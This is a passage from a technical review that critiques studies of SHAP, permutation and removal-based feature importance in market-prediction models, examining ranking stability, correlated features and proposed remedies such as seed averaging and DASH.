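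The high rank of fastK is unsurprising, because a close near the top of its recent range is usually above its five-day average, so fastK closely tracks the known part of the label. Several other highly ranked indicators also compare the price with its recent average or range. The ranking may correctly describe what the models use, but it is poor evidence that momentum predicts tomorrow's return. Rai and Soltanisehat don't name the importance measure they used for the ranking. They also explain individual predictions, but for one of their two examples the "explanation fit" is at most 4.46%, so the explanation captures very little of how the model behaves near that case.

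### Four causes of a changed ranking

The SPY and 36-indicator studies mainly raise questions about what a ranking means. Other studies compare rankings from different years, assets or random seeds, and must explain why they agree or differ. A ranking can change for four reasons, each of which calls for a different check:

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Keep the data fixed and repeat the training or the explanation with new seeds. |
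| Sampling noise | Retrain on resampled blocks of days from the same period. |
| Real change in the market | Compare the shift between periods with the variation among resamples within each period. |
| A model that has learned nothing | Shuffle the labels, retrain, and compare accuracy and rankings with those of the real model. |

Resampling whole blocks of days matters because features computed over rolling windows share data with those of neighboring days. Suppose the 10-day return's importance is 0.02 higher than the 12-day return's in 2023 and 0.02 lower in 2024, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across resamples in each year. The order has reversed, but the shift of 0.04 is slightly smaller than its standard deviation of 0.042, so it could easily occur in an unchanged market.

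In Chen's benchmark, XGBoost was right on 55.6% of test days in 2013–2019 and 65.3% in 2020–2023. The gap is more than two and a half standard errors, so it probably isn't just sampling noise, but it could have several explanations. For example, accuracy would rise if more of the daily move happened overnight, even if the trading session became no more predictable.

A classifier with no predictive skill still produces a complete importance chart, so its lack of skill is easy to miss. The chart can even be perfectly repeatable on the same rows, though it may change when new rows bring different noise.

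### Changing only the explainer's seed

Man and Chan, in *The best way to select features?*, study the random seed. They keep a trained random forest fixed and run three importance methods 100 times each. One is permutation importance. Another is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the forest's outputs around one prediction. The third is a version of SHAP that samples orders of features at random. Their instability index is

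$$I = \sqrt{\frac{V_{(1)}+\dots+V_{(k)}}{k}},$$

where $V_{(j)}$ is the variance of the rank of the $j$-th most important feature across runs. If two features simply take turns in first and second place, each has a variance of about 0.25 and the index for the pair is 0.5.

Permutation importance was the least stable method on the two synthetic and two public datasets. LIME was at least as stable as SHAP for the top features, so Man and Chan consider it the best suited to human interpretation. But on one of the synthetic datasets, LIME put one feature first in all 100 runs, while SHAP put a different one first in about 80. Both features were redundant, meaning they were combinations of the features that determined the label. Both methods were fairly stable but ranked different features first for the same forest, so stability couldn't settle which ranking was better.

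More sampling reduced the instability, but even with 1,000 repetitions it stayed above zero on three of the four datasets. Man and Chan found that removing the redundant features didn't solve this. One likely reason is that many unimportant features are almost tied, so a tiny sampling error can change their order. TreeSHAP avoids this sampling error.

Another dataset came from a live trading strategy, with 464 trades from 2013 to 2019 and 153 features. The forest predicts whether a trade will make money, and the strategy skips trades predicted to lose money. With all the features, the AUC on trades from 2018 and 2019 was 0.582. Selecting features by any of the three methods raised it to between 0.623 and 0.630. If the trades were evenly spread over time, the test set had only about 125 trades and the standard error of each AUC was about 0.05. The improvement could be chance, and the three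 methods' scores are too close to show that any one is better. The experiment is weak evidence on whether SHAP rankings of market features survive retraining, because the stability test didn't involve retraining the forest.

### Three folds and three top features

Mesfin used the first hour of trading in Micro E-mini Nasdaq 100 futures to predict whether the session would close more than ten points above its 10:30 price. The data covered 944 trading days. The gradient boosting model used 30 features, including twelve five-minute returns, the opening gap and a measure of recent volatility. Mesfin trained it on 2022, then retrained it on 2022–2023 and 2022–2024, and tested each version on the following year.

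The volatility measure ranked first in one fold, the sixth five-minute return in the next, and the tenth five-minute return in the last. Mesfin takes this to confirm that the model was fitting noise. The low accuracy is better evidence. Over all three test years, the model was right on 50.45% of days, while a rise of more than ten points happened on 51.80% of days in the full dataset.

The change of top feature is weaker evidence than it seems, because two features were in the top five in every fold. Mesfin notes this for the second five-minute return, but it was also true of the sixth. If each fold had ranked the 30 features at random, two or more would have made all three top-five lists only about 0.5% of the time. This overlap doesn't prove that those returns predict anything, because each later model's training data included all of the previous model's, so the same noise could have affected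 all three rankings.

Correlated inputs probably don't explain the change at the top of the ranking either. The sixth and tenth five-minute returns cover separate periods, unlike 10-day and 12-day returns, which overlap. Some features in the table are closely related, such as the cumulative return over the first hour, which is nearly the sum of the twelve five-minute returns. But no cumulative return appears in any top five.

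Mesfin doesn't name the importance measure, and the model, scikit-learn's HistGradientBoostingClassifier, has no built-in one. In Tsvika's course forum thread, *HistGradientBoostingClassifier Features importance*, a developer said the team had left out the usual tree-based score because of its known bias, and recommended permutation importance instead. Mesfin therefore most likely used permutation importance, but may have used SHAP. The choice matters because permutation importance relies on shuffling each feature, which barely changes the accuracy of a model with no skill on new data. The resulting ranking is then mostly noise, even if the model consistently relies on the same features.

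The study's permutation test shuffles the labels and retrains the model to see how often a model trained on meaningless labels does as well as the real one. Mesfin ran it 200 times on the last fold, where the real model was right on 54.76% of days. The shuffled models averaged 50.04%, and 13.5% of them matched or beat the real one. The result is not statistically significant, but the test year has only 168 days, so a model with a true accuracy of 53% would fail this test about five times out of six. The experiment is compatible with a model that has learned nothing or only a little.

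The shuffled models already existed, so comparing their importance rankings with those of the real models would have taken little extra work. If models trained on shuffled labels from successive years also kept two features in every top five, the market would not explain the stability of the second and sixth returns. The comparison would also have helped show whether the changes at the top of the ranking were unusually large.

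### Similar rankings for five coins

Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk make the strongest case for a stable market ranking. They trained CatBoost models on Bitcoin, Litecoin, Ethereum Classic, Enjin Coin and ROSE, which ranged from 1st to 100th in market value at the start of 2022. Their data has one observation per second from January 2022 to October 2025, or about 119 million per coin. Neighboring observations overlap, so there are far fewer independent cases, but sampling noise should still be much smaller than in a study of 944 days.

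Three groups of features dominate the SHAP charts for all five coins: order-flow imbalance, the gap between the best bid and ask (the spread), and how far recent trade prices were from the mid price. The responses also have similar shapes. More buying pressure raises the forecast return, but the effect levels off at the extremes. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk describe the rank correlations between coins as high and show them in a heatmap, but don't discuss the values in the text.

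Evidence that doesn't depend on SHAP also supports the imbalance result. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk compared the spot market for another coin, W, with a futures market where prices move in steps one-tenth the size. Imbalance in the spot order book had a correlation of 0.94 with the position of the futures price between the best spot bid and ask. When the spot price can move only in large steps, buying or selling pressure can change the order book before it moves the price. This known mechanism makes it much more likely that the high rank of imbalance reflects the market rather than an accident of training.

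The five coins aren't independent tests, though, because they trade on the same exchange and often move together, and the models use the same features and training procedure. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk also report that the rankings hold up when they replace their direction-aware objective with squared error. That check is less demanding than it sounds, because both sets of models train on squared error and the direction-aware measure only helps select among them.

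They write that SHAP values "account for feature interactions and correlations". The claim about correlations is at most partly true. They used TreeSHAP but don't say which setting. As shown earlier, the interventional setting ignores correlations, and the path-dependent setting reflects them only partly.

Agreement between coins can't reveal this problem, because the features have similar correlations in all five. Suppose that for every coin, three nearly identical measures of order flow each have a global importance of 0.3 and the spread has 0.4. The spread would always rank first, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it matters more than order flow, even though the three measures together move the forecast by about 0.9. Adding up the signed credits within each group of features would better test the claim that the same economic forces drive all five coins.

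SHAP values for a return forecast come much closer to explaining direction than those for a price forecast, because the sign of the forecast return is the predicted direction. But a feature also gets SHAP importance for changing the size of the forecast. Suppose the forecast is imbalance, which is +1 or −1, multiplied by the spread, which is 1 or 3, with all values equally likely and independent. Imbalance then has a global importance of 2 and the spread 0.5, although the spread never changes the direction. This may apply to the real models, since Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk find that wider spreads go with weaker predicted effects.

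Similar rankings also didn't lead to similar profits. In a simulation with market orders, the annualized return was 7% for Litecoin, 13% for Bitcoin, 578% for Ethereum Classic and 700% for ROSE. The ROSE return was largely due to a crash on October 10, 2025. Holding Bitcoin would have returned 83%. The simulation leaves out trading delays, which matter a great deal when positions last seconds. The rankings support the claim that the models respond to the same kinds of information, but not that this information is equally valuable for every coin.

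### From SHAP profiles to a simpler model

Few market studies test whether a SHAP chart leads to correct predictions about anything else, but Naviglio and Lillo (2026) do so in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*. They trained neural networks on trades in ten Nasdaq stocks during June 2024. Each network uses the last 20 returns and signed volumes to predict the next return and signed volume. Signed volume is positive when the buyer initiates the trade and negative when the seller does.

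SHAP gave the most credit to the latest trade. Buying pushed the predicted return up, with a diminishing effect for larger trades. The previous return changed the strength of this effect. If the last trade had left the price unchanged, the network predicted further movement in the direction of the trade. If the price had already moved, the predicted effect was weaker or reversed. Naviglio and Lillo turned these patterns into a formula that uses only the latest return $r_{t-1}$ and signed volume $v_{t-1}$:

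$$\hat r_t = \alpha + A\tanh(\beta v_{t-1}) + \operatorname{sign}(v_{t-1})\bigl[C - B\tanh(\lambda|r_{t-1}|)\bigr].$$

The function $\tanh$ rises steeply near zero and then levels off, which limits the effect of very large trades. The constants $A$, $B$, $C$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are positive, and $B$ is larger than $C$. The bracket therefore adds to the trade's effect when the price hasn't moved and works against it after a large move.

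SHAP does not appear to have given the latest trade too much credit, because a formula without the other 19 lags still predicted well. On the second half of the data, the formula explained an average of 8.5% of the variance in returns, compared with 7.1% for the neural networks and 5.0% for a linear model with 20 lags. It beat the linear model for all ten stocks and the networks for seven. Extending the formula to 20 lags raised its average by less than 0.1 percentage points.

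Correlation between inputs is also less of a concern here than with rolling windows, because each input describes a separate trade. Buying tends to follow buying, but even with 20 lags of both series, the linear model explained at most 11.5% of the variance in signed volume, so the correlation between any two signed volumes is probably at most about one third. At that level, interventional and conditional Shapley values should usually give similar rankings.

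The formula's success is better evidence about the market than about the networks, because a formula that predicts returns better than a network has probably captured something that the network learned imperfectly. Naviglio and Lillo could have checked whether the SHAP profiles describe the network accurately by fitting the formula to the network's forecasts and measuring how closely it reproduced them.

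It is also unclear how much SHAP contributed. Plots of average returns, made directly from the data, show many of the same patterns, and a researcher might have derived a similar formula from them alone. Naviglio and Lillo argue that SHAP separates the effect of the previous return from that of the previous trade, which simple averages can't do. Comparing the formula with one built without the SHAP profiles would have shown whether that separation improves the forecasts.

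## Removal tests: credited features and needed features

Naviglio and Lillo's formula suggests that a good forecast hardly needs 19 of the 20 lags in their networks. To check this directly with a removal test, the analyst drops a feature, retrains the model on the rest and measures how much accuracy falls on unseen data. The result can contradict the Shapley ranking even when neither is wrong, because retraining lets other features make up for the missing one.

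### Two vendors, one momentum signal

Here is an invented example. A linear model forecasts tomorrow's return from three features: the 10-day return from vendor A, the same 10-day return from vendor B, and order-book imbalance, which is independent of the other two. Momentum explains 1% of the variance in tomorrow's return and imbalance explains 0.5%. With all variables standardized, the results are as follows:

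| | Vendor A's return | Vendor B's return | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional importance, model uses only A | 0.080 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Interventional importance, model weights A and B equally | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Conditional importance, either model | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Explained variance lost after removal and retraining, percentage points | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing either vendor's return alone doesn't reduce performance, but removing both eliminates the whole momentum signal and lowers performance by one percentage point. A firm might cancel both subscriptions if it read the last row one column at a time, or think vendor A irreplaceable if it read only the first row.

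Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the general result for linear models. The loss from removing a feature is its squared weight times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. For two standardized features with equal weights $b$ and correlation $r$,

$$\text{loss from removing one} = b^2(1-r^2), \qquad \text{loss from removing both} = 2b^2(1+r).$$

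The loss from removing both features is $2/(1-r)$ times the loss from removing either one alone, where $r$ is the correlation between them. For the 10-day and 12-day returns, $r$ is 0.91, so the ratio is about 22.

Today's open and yesterday's close are an exception, because a model that uses the overnight gap needs both. Its weights on the two prices have opposite signs, and removing one price reduces performance by $(1+r)/2$ as much as removing both, where $r$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.999, that is 99.95%.

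Verdinelli and Wasserman also point out that if an analyst retrains on every subset of features and uses prediction error as the game's payoff, a feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of its removal losses across those models. Vendor A's return adds 1 percentage point when vendor B's is absent and nothing when it is present, so it gets 0.5, the same as imbalance. Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that this average adds little to an ordinary removal test and takes far more computation. They would rather say that nobody can estimate the separate importance of a perfectly duplicated feature than divide the credit by a rule.

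*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) reports a real example of the vendor pattern in a model that ranks candidate answers to mathematics problems. Removing either of two features alone barely changed performance, but removing both lowered it by 5.7%. The paper attributes this to the model's reliance on their combination. Substitution is a more natural explanation, because a model that needed the combination should perform worse when either feature is missing.

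### Turnover and size in Chinese stocks

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets*, compared SHAP with removal on 3,632 stocks in China's A-share market from 2009 to 2019. Their XGBoost model used 13 features to predict whether a stock would beat the median stock over the next month. The horizon is longer than in most of the studies above, and the label measures relative performance rather than direction. They retrained the model each month on the previous 60 months. Its average AUC over 55 test months was 0.547 (95% interval 0.532 to 0.563).

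Share turnover (how heavily a stock trades) had the highest global importance of any single feature, and company size had the second highest. Han and colleagues then removed seven groups of features, one at a time, and reran the whole test. Removing size caused the largest loss, and removing turnover caused only the third largest. They conclude that momentum and volatility can partly replace turnover, but nothing in the table can replace size.

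Comparing those ranks is misleading because turnover ranked first among 13 features but third among seven groups. Adding up the SHAP importances within each group gives a fairer comparison:

| Group | SHAP importance | SHAP rank | AUC change after removal | Removal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (3, 6 and 12 months) | 0.180 | 1 | −0.0032 | 4 |
| Turnover | 0.109 | 2 | −0.0037 | 3 |
| Company size | 0.109 | 3 | −0.0092 | 1 |
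| Profitability | 0.097 | 4 | −0.0051 | 2 |
| Valuation ratios | 0.071 | 5 | +0.0009 | 7 |
| Volatility | 0.052 | 6 | +0.0004 | 6 |
| Latest monthly return | 0.043 | 7 | −0.0015 | 5 |

Turnover now moves by only one place, while momentum drops from first to fourth. Some of that drop may come from adding the signed credits of the three overlapping momentum windows, since those credits may partly cancel.

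These group ranks give a rank correlation of 0.54, the same value Han and colleagues report. Seven groups are too few to support their reading of it as moderate agreement. The usual 5% critical value for seven items is about 0.79, and two unrelated rankings would reach 0.54 or higher about 12% of the time. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.9, so the figure is compatible with either strong agreement or none.

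Several of the removal ranks also depend on tiny differences. Removing valuation or volatility changed the AUC by less than 0.001, and the effects of removing turnover and momentum differed by 0.0005. When Han and colleagues tried other training settings on the full model, its AUC varied between 0.544 and 0.549, a spread as large as the loss from removing profitability.

The right check is a paired test, which compares the full and reduced models month by month so that months that are hard for both don't add noise. Han and colleagues don't report one. The interval around their AUC implies a month-to-month standard deviation of about 0.06. The loss from removing size would reach two standard errors if the monthly differences between the models had a standard deviation below 0.034, which seems quite possible. Separating turnover from momentum by two standard errors would require a standard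 deviation below 0.002.

So size probably matters more to this model's accuracy than the other groups, but the evidence that turnover is replaceable is weak. Removing a feature can also cause little loss because the model used it heavily without predicting any better. Removing turnover, momentum and volatility together would help distinguish these explanations. Their separate AUC changes add up to a loss of 0.0065, and a clearly larger joint loss would suggest substitution. Han and colleagues don't report that test.

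Their data also leave out delisted companies. They argue that this can't affect the comparison of rankings because it only shifts the level of returns, but that holds only if delisting is unrelated to the features. If small companies fail more often, leaving out the failures makes small size look like a better predictor of high returns than it was.

### Retraining an XRP model

Donhauzer, Cesana and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly prediction in XRP price with topological features*, found closer agreement between SHAP and retraining, but they tested only two features. Their neural network predicts the weekly dollar change in the price of the cryptocurrency XRP, rather than its direction. Seven of its nine inputs are market and sentiment indicators. The other two describe the network of payments between XRP wallets: the change in the number of separate clusters of wallets and in how often a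 certain small pattern of payments occurs.

They trained the network 20 times and averaged the SHAP ranks over eight test weeks with unusually large price changes. The cluster feature had the best average rank, 2.7, and the payment pattern had 6.7. They also retrained the network with neither feature, with each one alone and with both. In those eight weeks, adding the cluster feature reduced the typical error by 9.9%, adding the payment pattern reduced it by 2.3%, and adding both reduced it by 12.4%. The separate reductions add up to 12.2%, almost the same as the reduction from adding both, so the two features don't seem to replace each other.

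Retraining therefore confirms that the cluster feature helps more than the payment pattern, but not that the cluster feature is the most important input, because the seven other features stayed in every version of the model. Two of them, the XRP price (3.0) and a measure of Bitcoin miners' revenue (2.9), had nearly the same SHAP rank. Over the whole test period, the average ranks of all nine features were between 4.4 and 5.5, close to the 5 that random ordering would give.

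Retraining 20 times averages out the randomness of training, but the test still covers only eight weeks, some of them around a single court decision in April 2021. Donhauzer and colleagues also chose the cluster feature from a larger set because it was most strongly associated with the next week's price change. They don't say whether they left the test weeks out of that calculation. If they didn't, some of the gain comes from the selection.

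### Stable rankings outside markets

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) tested both stability and removal with far more data in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*. Their XGBoost model uses 13 features, such as problem difficulty and a student's past accuracy, to predict whether the student will answer a question correctly. On the larger of their two datasets, which has 2.6 million answers from 18,022 students, the model's AUC was 0.777.

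The SHAP rankings hardly changed across different splits of the students, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.99 on both datasets. The path-dependent and interventional rankings agreed almost as closely. The removal test also supported the top of the ranking. On the larger dataset, retraining without the five highest-ranked features reduced the AUC to 0.647, compared with an average of 0.750 after removing five features at random. Rankings by split gain and permutation importance did about as well on this test, so the result doesn't favor Shapley values in particular.

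The order in which features were removed shows that the accuracy measures could substitute for one another. The two features ranked after problem difficulty were measures of past accuracy, and removing each lowered AUC by only 0.009. Removing the next two, accuracy on recent questions and response time, lowered AUC by 0.068 and left the model with no measure of accuracy. Response time probably explains little of that drop, because removing it and its recent average from the full model lowered AUC by only 0.007.

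Even with such stable rankings, SHAP and removal tests ranked the feature groups differently. The four features describing a student's past performance had a higher total SHAP importance than the two difficulty features on both datasets, but removing the difficulty features reduced accuracy more.

The removal test also revealed a programming error. An early encoding of skill difficulty let the trees memorize the training labels. The feature accounted for about 36% of total SHAP importance, while the AUC on new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The model probably did rely heavily on this feature, as the SHAP values indicated, but that reliance was making its predictions worse.

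### Changing a feature without retraining

Permutation importance takes much less computation than removal because it needs no retraining. Hooker and Mentch (2019) compare the two for a linear model in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. Shuffling a standardized feature with coefficient $b$ raises the mean squared error by $2b^2$, whatever its correlations with other features. If the model has two equally weighted features with correlation $r$, retraining without one of them raises the error by only $b^2(1-r^2)$. For the 10-day and 12-day returns, permutation importance is about 12 times the removal loss. Permutation importance is the better guide to the effect of a broken data feed, while removal loss is more useful when the firm cancels a feed.

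With more flexible models, correlated features also introduce real errors into permutation importance rankings. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features, five of which had a weight of 1, and gave two of those five a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. In a linear model, the five features had similar importance. The error occurs because shuffling one of the pair creates inputs unlike any in the training data, which also causes errors in interventional Shapley values.

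Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) recommend methods that stay close to the real data, such as retraining the model or replacing a feature only with values that are plausible given the other features. In their simulation, these methods agreed with one another and gave the correlated pair less importance. They consider the most reliable diagnostic for correlated features to be removing or permuting the pair together and then retraining.

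Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, developed a restricted form of permutation. They transform the features to a normal distribution so that the new values stay in range, predict each feature from the others, and shuffle only the prediction errors. For Hooker and Mentch's simulation, they calculate that the correct importance of each correlated feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The lower value correctly measures the information that only that feature carries. The feature's weight in the outcome is still 1, so an analyst who wants to know how strongly the outcome responds to it would rank it equal to the other three.

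They also found unreasonable SHAP values. A linear regression with interactions valued one Boston house at $6,000, but the property tax rate's SHAP value was $448,000. The calculation had combined the house's features with those of other houses, and some of the resulting predictions were near −$1 million. The effect was small for a random forest. Boosted trees should also be less prone to such extremes, since they can't extend a slope beyond the data, but their rankings can still change.

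Passing a test on the fixed model doesn't guarantee useful results after retraining. Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Explainability*, trained a neural network twice, with the same settings and random seed, to identify crops from ten bands of satellite light. Small differences in computation produced two different but equally accurate models. In both, masking the bands with the highest Shapley values degraded the predictions much faster than masking bands at random.

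They then trained new models on only five bands. For the first original model, the five top-ranked bands gave significantly worse results than the five lowest-ranked. For the second, the top five gave significantly better results, although they differed from the first model's top five by only one band. The likely reason is redundancy. By one measure, any five of the ten bands have only as much independent variation as 1.35 to 2.62 uncorrelated bands. A top-five list can therefore include several bands with much the same information and omit one that adds something new.

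### Planted signals

In a planted-signal test, researchers build the data, so they know which features determine the outcome, but a trained model may not use all of them. In an example from *AttributionLab* (2023), objects at the center and at the edge of an image both indicate the right label. A neural network reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that gave the center no credit would be correct about the network.

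*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) shows how to make the model use the planted feature. It reassigns labels so that the original features lose predictive power, then adds a feature that matches the new labels, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An accurate model has to use the watermark, so an explanation that gives it no credit is wrong about the model. *AttributionLab* instead designs the network to use specific features, but warns that testing explanations only on designed networks may give biased results.

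A SHAP ranking can also differ from the planted rule because the model didn't fully learn the rule. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) calculated SHAP values for the process that generated an artificial time series and compared them with those for a forecasting model trained on it. The rankings were similar, except that the month had less importance in the model than in the process. The model had learned only a weak version of the seasonal pattern, so the low SHAP value probably described the model accurately.

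In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) planted signals at particular times in the input history of forecasting models. They recovered those times by calculating Shapley values for the reduction in forecast error. They also found that masking inputs one at a time gives too little credit to inputs that can replace each other. Suppose a model forecasts a signal $s$ perfectly by adding half of each of two identical copies. Setting one copy to zero gives a squared error of $s^2/4$, while setting both to zero gives $s^2$. The two single-input scores therefore add up to half the total, whereas Shapley values give each copy $s^2/2$.

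In their simulations with groups of correlated features, Caraker and colleagues treat equal credit within each group as correct, but they acknowledge that an uneven split can be correct for a particular model. A low score on their test therefore doesn't show that SHAP has misdescribed the model.

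## Tests of proposed remedies

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that treating equal credit as the correct answer favors their own remedy, which averages importance over many retrained models and so tends to even out credit within a group. Checking whether repeated runs agree is a fairer test of averaging because it doesn't require a correct answer. Other remedies include testing which pairs of features are unstable, explaining features in groups, and redesigning the inputs before training.

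### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' procedure, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree can use only 10% to 50% of the features, so different models rely on different members of a correlated group. DASH keeps the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, then picks up to 30 of them that differ most in the features they use. It computes interventional Shapley values for each of these models and averages them across the models for each prediction.

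Seed averaging is simpler. The analyst trains 30 models with the same settings but different random seeds, then averages their Shapley values.

The researchers compared these methods in their simulation with 50 features in ten groups. Stability is the average rank correlation between 50 repetitions, each with newly simulated data:

| Method | Linear outcome, correlation 0 | Linear outcome, correlation 0.9 | Nonlinear outcome, correlation 0.9 | Seconds per run |
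|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.811 | 44 |
| One very large model | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.778 | 6 |
| Seed averaging | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.857 | 234 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.887 | 140 |

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging affected the top of the ranking more than these figures suggest. The average similarity between top-five sets was about 0.55 for the best tuned model, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for seed averaging.

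Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging independently trained models, however the analyst chooses them. In the linear simulation, averaging models picked at random from those that passed DASH's accuracy filter gave a stability of 0.976. DASH did better than seed averaging on the nonlinear outcome and on the breast cancer data. On the breast cancer data, stability rose from 0.376 for the best tuned model to 0.862 with seed averaging and 0.925 with DASH. On the superconducting materials dataset, DASH reached 0.964, but averaging the most accurate models without selecting for diversity reached 0.976.

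DASH took about 3.2 times as long as the usual workflow, and seed averaging took about 5.4 times as long. Computing time grows quickly in walk-forward testing. Training thirty models at each of the 800 steps in Chen's SPY benchmark would require 24,000 models in total.

Averaging over seeds also leaves most of the sampling noise. In the experiment that crossed seven datasets with seven training seeds, DASH cut the variation due to the seed by 86% but the variation due to the dataset by only 31%. A trading firm has only one price history, so an average over seeds can be almost perfectly repeatable and still reflect chance patterns in that history. Retraining on resampled blocks of days brings some of this noise into the comparison.

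### What the average describes

An averaged ranking describes what a training procedure tends to produce, which may not match the model a firm has deployed. The earlier model uses only the 10-day return, with an importance of 0.08 for that return and 0 for the 12-day return. If half of retrained models use one return and half use the other, the average is 0.04 for each. A desk relying on this average would expect a fault in the 12-day return to affect its forecasts, but the deployed model doesn't use that return.

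Caraker and colleagues reply that DASH is an offline audit tool, so the firm keeps its single model and records that model's own ranking beside the DASH average. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend that model's own Shapley values, with a warning about instability.

This largely answers the objection, as long as readers keep the two rankings separate. The suggested disclosure makes that harder by telling readers to treat unstable features as "interchangeable contributors". The 10-day and 12-day returns may be interchangeable during training, but not in a deployed model that uses only one of them. DASH also varies the training settings, so its average describes a different procedure from the firm's. Averaging over seeds with the production settings avoids this.

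Another solution is to deploy a combined model that outputs the average log-odds of 30 models. Because Shapley values are additive, the combined model's Shapley values are exactly the average of the individual models' signed values, provided all the calculations use the same background data. The ranking then describes the model in use. In the example, averaging the 10-day and 12-day models produces the best linear forecast, which weights both returns equally. Every forecast requires running all the models, which could matter at horizons of a second or less.

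### Testing pairs of features

An analyst who has retrained a model several times still has to decide which differences in rank to trust. Caraker and colleagues propose a test for each pair of features. Let $d$ be the mean difference in global importance across $M$ independently retrained models, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of that difference. The test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{|d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}.$$

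They treat the pair as unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96. They also calculate how many models an average needs in order to have at most a 5% chance of reversing the long-run order:

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{s^2}{d^2},$$

where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution. If $s = 0.04$ and $d = 0.01$, the result is 43.4, so the analyst needs 44 models.

The researchers suggest estimating $s$ and $d$ from a pilot run of five models, but five is often too few. In this example, the standard error of the estimated gap would be 0.018, nearly twice the gap. If the pilot overestimated the gap by one standard error, the formula would give 6 models instead of 44.

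A pair can also pass the test even though individual models often disagree about its order. Suppose the mean gap is half its standard deviation. About 31% of individual models then reverse the average order, but $M = 25$ models give $Z = 0.5\times\sqrt{25} = 2.5$ on average, and the pair passes. Training more models makes $Z$ larger without making any individual model more reliable. Caraker and colleagues state that pairs above the threshold flip in at most about 2.5% of models, but this contradicts their formula for the flip rate, $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, which gives 31% here.

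The ratio $d/s$ is a better guide to whether the next model will rank two features in the same order. Among 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, those with a ratio between 0.5 and 1 had an average flip rate of 22.9% per model, against a predicted 22.7%. Between 1.96 and 3, the rate was 0.3%. The formula was less accurate for ratios below 0.5, where it predicted 40% and the actual rate was 18%.

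One of the paper's results makes averaging look more effective than it is. For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, the flip rate was 45% for single models, 30% for averages of 25 and zero for averages of 50. But the researchers had trained only 50 models. If they drew each average from those models without replacement, every average of 50 used all 50 models, so the ranking could not flip. By their formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

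They also offer a quick screen that needs only one model. It compares how many trees split on each feature and flags pairs whose counts are too similar to separate. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 flagged pairs were unstable, but these were only 27% of all unstable pairs, so a pair that isn't flagged may still be unstable. On datasets with many features, between 48% and 67% of flagged pairs were unstable.

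Another diagnostic, the Feature Stability Index, divides the variation in a feature's Shapley values across models by the feature's importance. Caraker and colleagues recommend looking for features that score high on both importance and the index, which they interpret as a sign of correlation. But in their simulation, the index had a rank correlation of about −0.99 with true importance, so almost no feature could be in the upper half on both measures, even when every feature belonged to a highly correlated group.

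### Resampling only the test rows

Some stability checks don't retrain the model. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, trained XGBoost to detect fraud in a dataset of 590,540 card transactions. They drew 30 random samples of 200 test transactions, ranked the features in each and used Kendall's $W$ to measure how closely the rankings agreed. $W$ was 0.9912, which they call near-perfect and suitable for documentation under SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing model risk.

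All 30 rankings describe the same trained model. Their high agreement shows that 200 transactions are enough to estimate that model's ranking, but it doesn't show whether retraining would change the ranking. If a classifier used only the 10-day return, that feature would rank first in every sample of test days, even if the next retrained model used only the 12-day return.

Simulations by Caraker and colleagues support the same conclusion. At a correlation of 0.9, the average flip rate within groups was 18.7% for single models and 18.8% when they averaged importance over resampled rows. Averaging over 25 retrained models reduced it to 3.7%.

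A low score on Uddin and Aziz's test is more informative than a high one. Their recurrent neural network scored 0.4962, so its ranking depended heavily on which transactions they explained or on approximation error in the explainer. A ranking that varies this much even without retraining is unreliable.

### Explaining groups of features

If the order of the 10-day and 12-day returns is arbitrary, an analyst can report their combined importance. In *Machine Learning for Asset Managers*, López de Prado (2020) proposed calculating importance for clusters of similar features. The first step, described in the software documentation *Feature Clusters*, is to measure how strongly the features depend on one another and divide them into clusters. To calculate clustered permutation importance, the analyst then shuffles all the features in a cluster together.

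Adding up separate permutation scores understates the importance of inputs that can replace each other, just as masking them one at a time does. A formula in *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) shows that when a regression divides its weight equally between two copies of a feature, their scores add up to half the importance the feature would have alone. With five copies, the total is a fifth. Shuffling all the copies together recovers the full amount.

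Man and Chan found in *The best way to select features?* that importance rankings vary with the random seed, and they then tested clustering on the same datasets. Chan (2021) reports that the order of the top two clusters in the breast cancer data almost never changed over 100 seeds. Selecting features by cluster also raised the accuracy of a model of monthly S&P 500 returns from 51.7% to 58.3%.

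Those percentages are consistent with a test set of 60 months, in which case the improvement would be four more correct months. Chan's company also sells the method as a commercial product. The stable order is also less impressive than it sounds because the S&P 500 features formed only two clusters, so the ranking involved one pair rather than the 91 pairs involved in ranking the 14 features individually.

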